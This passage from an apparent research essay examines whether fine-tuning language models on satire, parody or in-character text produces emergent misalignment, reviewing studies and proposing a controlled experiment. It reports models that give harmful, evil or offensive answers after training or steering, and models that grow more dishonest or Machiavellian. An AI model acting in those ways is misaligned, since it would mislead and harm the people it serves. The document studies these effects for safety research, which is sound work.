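where $\mu$ is the average of the training prompts' vectors $h_i$. The direction $v$ determines *what* the model acquires, and the similarity $\mu \cdot h$ determines how much of it appears on a given prompt. Real networks have many layers, and different examples push in different directions, but even this simple case produces a persona that fades with distance.

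Li and colleagues' main result therefore rules out a complete switch to an evil character that behaves the same everywhere, but it doesn't rule out a persona tied to context. Wang and colleagues did not find a complete switch either. Different datasets activated different mixtures of features, and the mixture for insecure code differed most from the others, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that code is unusual. Distance alone also doesn't explain why a model trained on bad car advice suggests robbing a bank rather than just giving worse advice about everything.

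Su and colleagues can also explain the fading by supposing that distant prompts don't bring out the character. But unless they specify in advance which prompts will, almost any pattern of behaviour would fit their account. Measuring the toxic persona feature on each of Li and colleagues' prompts would test the combined explanation. If the feature rises most on the nearby prompts, and its rise predicts evil answers better than distance does, similarity would be affecting the answers through a represented character.

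### A feature for satire is not a satirist's attitude

The sarcasm features show that GPT-4o represents something about satirical text, but not that it shares the satirist's view. A satirist who recommends ignoring global warming wants readers to take it seriously, so a model that adopted this attitude should become less likely to give harmful advice. Steering GPT-4o towards sarcastic advice instead made it more misaligned. The steering seems to produce the voice a satirist puts on without the disapproval behind it.

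The toxic persona feature also responds to text whose writers disapprove of the speaker. One of its top-activating passages is a news article about an Australian award for sexist remarks. The journalist quotes, without endorsing it, a slogan that made light of rape, along with the organiser's comment that the year's list was the worst in recent memory. In this passage, at least, the feature responds to the mocked voice rather than the authorial stance. The sarcasm and satire feature responds strongly to reports that somebody else was being sarcastic, so it may track the subject or tone of a passage more than its writer's attitude.

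The steered models may also have been joking. Wang and colleagues' grading instructions counted a harmful answer as evil even if the model seemed to mean it as a joke. That is reasonable for safety, but it means the scores don't distinguish malice from black humour. Asking a steered model whether a friend should follow its advice might help tell the two apart, since a satirist who stepped out of character would say no.

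A stricter test would hold the words constant. An experimenter could introduce the same bigoted monologue as either a sincere speech or the work of a satirist who despises the speaker, and look for a feature that distinguishes the two cases. Steering that feature toward the satirical case should make the model more critical of bigotry on unrelated questions. If it only made the model produce more monologues, the feature would represent a genre rather than an attitude.

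## Satire, parody and unreliable narrators as training text

A model can learn a satirist's disapproval only if something in the training text reveals it. Some satirists comment in their own voice around the one they mock, while others leave only small signs within the mocked voice. Theories of irony differ on what a reader must infer from such signs.

### Two accounts of irony

In 1981 Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson explained irony through the distinction between using words and mentioning them. Suppose a man promises sunshine for a picnic, it pours, and his friend says "Lovely weather". On Sperber and Wilson's account, she is echoing his forecast to show that she finds it ridiculous, not making a claim about the weather. To understand her, a listener has to notice the echo, identify whose thought it is and recognize her attitude to it. The thought may come from a real remark, a common opinion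 or an imagined person. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) follows Wilson in describing sarcasm as expressing dissociation from an earlier proposition, often with contempt.

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig proposed a different account in 1984, in which the friend pretends to be a foolish person who would call this weather lovely, speaking to someone who would agree. She expects her real listener to recognize the pretence, as well as her attitude to the character and to anyone who would believe that character. Clark and Gerrig thought this account suited *A Modest Proposal* better, because nobody had recommended eating children, so Swift had no such proposal to echo. A defender of the echoic account can reply that Swift echoed a real way of reasoning about the poor and exaggerated its conclusion.

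Because pretence is especially important in parody, *Analyzing Political Parody in Social Media* (2020) relates parody detection to authorship attribution, the task of working out who wrote a text.

The two accounts differ in how much a model could gain by representing the satirist. If every ironic sentence echoes a thought in order to reject it, the rejection may affect the wording throughout. If the satirist is playing a character, whole pages can be exactly what that character would say, and a model can predict them by representing only the character. Representing the satirist as well lowers the loss only where the satirist breaks character, as when Swift's narrator mentions the landlords. Training on a long, well-acted performance therefore does little to favour representing the stance behind it.

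Writers sometimes expect readers to admire an unreliable narrator rather than ridicule him, as Mark Twain does in *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck believes that he is doing wrong by helping Jim escape from slavery, and decides to go to hell for it. A model that learned only the surface content of the passage, that helping a slave escape is a sin, would learn the opposite of what Twain meant.

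Small models have trouble with unreliable narrators. Gupta and colleagues asked models to sort the narrators of satirical news into four types, including the naif, who reports something troubling without seeing what is wrong with it, and the madman, who is far too emotional about something trivial. Llama 3.1 8B labeled the narrator a naif in 354 of 500 Australian articles, while Mistral 7B labeled the narrator a madman in 295 of them. The label apparently depended more on the model than on the article. The small models also often restated an article's invented people and events as if they were real.

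### Where the satirist's attitude appears

A mocked voice can appear in training text with no context, with a satire label, or as a quotation in a critic's text. The content, intent and frame views make different predictions for each form.

When the text contains only the satirical voice, the content view predicts that the model will adopt the mocked opinions. The intent view's prediction depends on how easily the satire can be recognized. Suppose that one such monologue in ten is satire, and that a satirist is 20 times as likely as a sincere speaker to write a line that suggests satire. One such line raises the probability of satire from 10% to 69%, and a second raises it to 98%. Adding two of these lines to otherwise identical monologues could therefore change what the model learns if the intent view is right, while the content view predicts almost no change. On the frame view, the model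 may use the voice for every question about the monologues' subject if the examples have little else in common.

Labeling the monologue as satire should make little difference if the content view is right. Under the other two views, the label should keep the mocked opinions out of the model's ordinary answers, but under the frame view, the mocked voice should still return when a prompt resembles the label.

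Quotation by a critic is more complicated, because the critic's sentences are training text too. If the loss counts every token, it has two parts:

$$L = -\sum_{j \in \text{voice}} \log p(t_j \mid t_{<j}) \;-\; \sum_{j \in \text{critic}} \log p(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

The second part trains the model to write criticism directly. The disapproval is now part of the content, so the content view can also predict a critical model. The intent view predicts the same result because the critic states the stance explicitly. On the frame view, the mocked opinions remain inside quotations.

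The order of the text also matters. A rebuttal that follows a quotation cannot change how the model predicts the quoted words, so it affects training only through the loss on its own tokens. If an experimenter masks that loss, the rebuttal has no effect on training, but an introduction masked the same way can still change how the model predicts the quotation.

### Whether readers recognize the stance

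Five searches of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment that fine-tuned a model on satire, parody or sarcasm and then tested its attitudes. The searches did not cover the wider web or research forums, so such an experiment may exist. The closest published work tests whether models can recognize and produce irony, and how training on a character changes them.

People often miss irony too. Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users to submit one sarcastic tweet and three others of their own, and to explain the sarcasm. One user's tweet thanked an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The user explained that the author had berated them for supposedly lying about a flight. The tweet doesn't mention this, so a reader who wasn't there has little chance of recognizing the user's real attitude.

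Oprea and Magdy asked people to label other people's tweets as sarcastic or not, and these labels matched the writers' own with an F-score of only 0.616 out of 1. The F-score combines the share of sarcastic tweets that readers identify with the share of tweets they label sarcastic that really are. Detection systems that had scored up to 0.874 on earlier datasets scored no more than 0.364 on this one. The earlier datasets took their labels mostly from hashtags or readers' judgements, and apparently contained more obvious sarcasm.

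Political views affect whether people recognize satire. In 2009 Heather LaMarre and colleagues published an experiment with 332 people who watched *The Colbert Report*, in which the comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative commentator. Conservatives and liberals found him about equally funny. But conservatives were more likely to think he only pretended to joke and meant what he said, while liberals were more likely to think he was being satirical. An experimenter who needs to know what a satirist meant should therefore ask the satirist rather than a panel of readers.

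*FanChuan* (2025) tested whether language models could detect parody, which it defines as imitating a role or position opposite to one's own. Its dataset contains 21,210 Chinese and English comments from online disputes. In a dispute about whether a man should hand over his salary to his girlfriend, one commenter mocked the demand by pretending to support it. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an F-score of 39.5% on English TikTok comments about Donald Trump and 15.9% on Chinese comments about an education dispute.

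These scores look worse than they are because few of the comments were parodies. If the test comments had the same mix as the full datasets, calling every comment a parody would have scored about 11% on both sets. GPT-4o did much better on the English comments but only slightly better on the Chinese ones. Giving GPT-4o background information and the comment each one replied to raised its average over all seven datasets from 24.0% to 28.5%, but Qwen2.5 did slightly worse with the same information.

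The models in that test date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. But neither benchmark involved training a model on parody and then testing which opinions it expressed. They are relevant to the intent view only because a model that cannot distinguish a parody from a sincere comment cannot learn the parody's satirical intent.

### Training a model to be ironic

In *I'm sure you're a real scholar yourself* (Balestrucci, Casola and colleagues, 2024), researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B on ironic replies to social media posts and another on replies without irony. Human raters found the first copy's reply more ironic for 325 of 522 posts, and the second copy's for 130.

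The ironic model sometimes wrote offensive or racist replies, which Balestrucci and colleagues attributed to the style of the data. This fits both the content view and the frame view, because the prompts had asked for ironic replies. The researchers did not ask the model for its opinions in ordinary conversation or compare it with a copy trained on equally offensive but sincere replies.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models eleven characters, including a sarcastic one. For each character, they wrote about ten first-person statements and had a stronger model answer questions in that character. They trained the small models to prefer those answers to their own, then trained them on 12,000 transcripts in which the models described themselves or talked to themselves in character.

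When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refused. The sarcastic version also steered the user towards legal supplements, but first joked that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. Maiya and colleagues describe this as a change of manner rather than content. This is only one example, but it suggests that sarcasm alone need not make a model harmful.

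But this character is a poor substitute for a satirical monologue, because it jokes about other people in its own voice instead of speaking as the person it mocks. Maiya and colleagues also measured which personality traits the models preferred to show, not whether a model had adopted an opinion that its training text ridiculed.

### Speaking for a character without believing it

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, came closer to that question using historical characters. They collected statements now known to be false that each character would have believed, such as Darwin's view that light travels through an invisible ether. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as the characters, using either 300 questions and answers per character or Maiya and colleagues' method.

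They tested the models with the character's system prompt in place. In one test, the model had already made one of the false statements, and the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the false statement. They also used a probe to measure how far training had moved the model's internal representation of the statements from false (0) towards true (1). For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model on bad medical advice and tested it on statements related to misalignment, such as denials of historical atrocities.

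| Training | Stood by the false statement | Reasoned from it | Movement towards "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 questions and answers in character | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Open character training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Bad medical advice | 56% | 82% | 0.28 (historical evil) |

After the simpler training, the model spoke fluently as the character but usually withdrew the false statement when the user objected, often while staying in character. This is encouraging for satire because it shows that a model can learn a voice without firmly adopting the claims made in it. Open character training made the model much more committed to the false statement, so the result depends heavily on the training method.

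These characters were sincere, however, and a system prompt kept the model in character during the tests, so the results do not show what a model would say in its own voice after training on characters whom their writers despised. The last row also uses different statements from the first two, so the table does not show that bad advice changes beliefs more than character training does. In a separate comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues gave a character model as much training as the misaligned model, and the misaligned model still showed larger effects.

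The kind of character may also matter. Su and colleagues found that flattering characters and characters that confidently invent facts carried over to new subjects more strongly than an evil character did. Satirists often mock flatterers and confident fools, so a model trained on satire might learn to flatter or confidently invent facts even if it never became cruel.

### Suitable answers in unsuitable places

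The words of a satirical monologue are acceptable as comedy but not as advice. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, studied whether answers that are right in one setting spread to a setting where they are wrong. They trained four small models on 1,000 examples in which choosing by sex is normal, as in animal breeding, and then asked about equality between men and women. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. Training on advice to share research data had a similar but smaller effect on questions about users' privacy.

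This result is hard to explain on the intent view, because advice about breeding cattle doesn't imply a bad motive. The content view fits better, although the effect was narrow. At most 2% of answers to the standard emergent misalignment questions were misaligned. The frame view can explain the result if the models tied the behaviour to a type of question broad enough to include both cattle and people.

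Bakman and colleagues deliberately wrote test questions that resembled the training questions. When they reworded the privacy questions, misalignment fell but stayed well above its original level. Adding general safety data to the training did not reliably help, but adding good answers about the affected subject did. A model trained on satire could therefore pass the usual questions about wishes and money and still repeat the mocked opinions when asked about the people those opinions concern.

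### Examples to continue and evidence to consult

When satire quotes its target, the critic presents the mocked words as evidence about someone else. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested the effect of a similar difference in framing within a prompt. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview sets of eight harmful answers about finance or extreme sports, either as earlier examples of how to respond or as excerpts from documents, and then asked it 64 questions, many on other subjects.

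The examples and the documents contained the same harmful answers, word for word, but the rate of misaligned answers was about 30 percentage points higher after training on the examples. After training on the documents, it stayed below 1%. On a stricter set of 35 questions unrelated to money or risk, the rate was 28.6% after the financial examples and 1.1% after the documents with the same answers.

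When Liu and colleagues kept the question-and-answer format but called the answers negative examples or cases involving other people, the answers had no effect, so the format was not the cause of the misalignment. But an instruction to continue in the same style raised the misalignment rate from 0% to 68% even when the answers came from documents. The same instruction had no effect with harmless documents, so misalignment required both harmful text and a cue to continue it.

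Grok 4.1 mostly ignored such invitations when the harmful answers came from a software tool, but followed them more often when those answers appeared as its own earlier replies. Liu and colleagues found no difference between the two cases in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5.

For Gemini, at least, the labels in a prompt worked far better than the disclaimers Slocum and colleagues used in training. A plausible reason is that a model can read an excerpt in a prompt without having to write it, whereas training on the excerpt rewards the model for continuing it word by word. In that respect, fine-tuning resembles the instruction that made Gemini follow the harmful documents. Liu and colleagues changed only prompts, so they did not test this comparison.

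### The missing experiment

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same 1,000 monologues and vary only how the monologues are presented. The mocked opinion should be one on which the original model gives mixed answers, such as a pompous motorist's demand to ban bicycles from city centres. If the monologues mocked bigotry, which a chat model already rejects firmly, training could hardly make the model more critical, and the experiment would miss the result that most clearly supports the intent view.

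The experiment needs four main datasets.

- **Sincere:** the prompt attributes the monologue to a campaigner who means every word.
- **Bare:** the prompt asks for a monologue about bicycles and gives no hint of its purpose.
- **Labelled:** the prompt calls the monologue satire and states that its writer disagrees with the speaker.
- **Quoted:** the prompt contains the opening of a critic's essay, which introduces the monologue as an example of bad reasoning.

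In the main runs, the loss should be computed only on the monologue, so that every copy trains on the same words. Further runs could compute the loss on the whole text, with the critic's rebuttal added, to show how much of any change comes from learning to write criticism. The satirists should say what they meant, and a separate panel should judge how obvious the satire is without a label.

The sincere dataset has a precedent. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on left-leaning or right-leaning text moved a model's scores on political tests in the expected direction. But fine-tuning on text that isn't about politics can also shift a model's political answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes one model trained to prefer coastal teams and another trained to prefer Southern ones. Both models'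 political answers moved away from the original model's, usually in similar ways. The satire experiment therefore needs a fifth copy, trained on comic monologues about an unrelated subject, as a neutral control.

Training a chat model on raw satirical articles could give a null result because the model becomes incoherent, as often happened with the chat models that Vetter and colleagues trained on web pages. Running the experiment on both chats and plain documents would help rule this out.

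Each copy would then rate its agreement with statements about bicycles in three settings. In the default setting, the user asks for the model's opinion. In the satirical setting, the user asks the same questions as part of a comedy show. In the last setting, the system prompt reverses the training label: "This is not satire. Give your own view." The table shows what each view predicts.

| Training data | Test setting | Content view | Intent view | Frame view |
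|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Default | Agrees with the motorist | Agrees | Little change |
| Bare | Default | Agrees | Agrees if the satire is hard to recognize, otherwise unchanged or more critical | Agrees if the question resembles the training prompts |
| Labelled | Default | Agrees | Unchanged or more critical | Little change |
| Quoted | Default | Agrees | Unchanged or more critical | Little change |
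| Labelled | Satirical | Agrees | Speaks as the motorist, but disowns the opinion if asked | Speaks as the motorist |
| Labelled | "This is not satire" | Agrees | Unchanged or more critical | May speak as the motorist, because the prompt resembles the label |

The satirical setting does little to distinguish the intent view from the frame view unless the experimenter asks a further question, such as whether the user should really vote for the ban, because on the pretence account someone who understands the act can drop it. Reversing the label is a more direct test, since it keeps much of the wording but removes the reason to speak as the motorist. A paraphrase with the same meaning but few of the same words would also test whether the model responds to the label's meaning or its wording.

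The questions should also cover subjects other than bicycles. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), training a model on pseudoscientific claims about food affected its attitudes on many other subjects. On a scale from scientific to credulous, it scored +0.88 on health, +0.79 on gardening and +0.58 on financial decisions. Satire might also teach a general attitude, such as contempt for other people's convenience, that questions about traffic would not reveal.

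Training on the monologues might also make a model less honest in general without making it dislike bicycles. Satire often exaggerates, so the monologues would contain claims that the model strongly disbelieves. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on such claims, internal measures of dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism rose. A set of standard alignment questions would catch this failure.

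Training runs vary, so one copy per dataset would not be enough. For the usual chance of detecting a real difference (80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm), the number of runs per dataset is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If agreement varies by 5 points between runs and a difference of 8 points matters, each dataset needs about seven runs.

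The main result could then be a single ratio. If $A$ is the average agreement with the motorist in the default setting,

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{labelled}} - A_{\text{neutral}}}{A_{\text{sincere}} - A_{\text{neutral}}}$$

A ratio near 1 would mean that calling the monologues satire made no difference, as the content view predicts. A ratio near 0 would fit either the frame view or the weaker form of the intent view. A negative ratio would mean that the model had moved towards the satirist's own opinion. The ratio is meaningful only if the sincere monologues clearly change the model's default opinions. They might not if the frame view is right, because "a campaigner who means every word" is also a frame.
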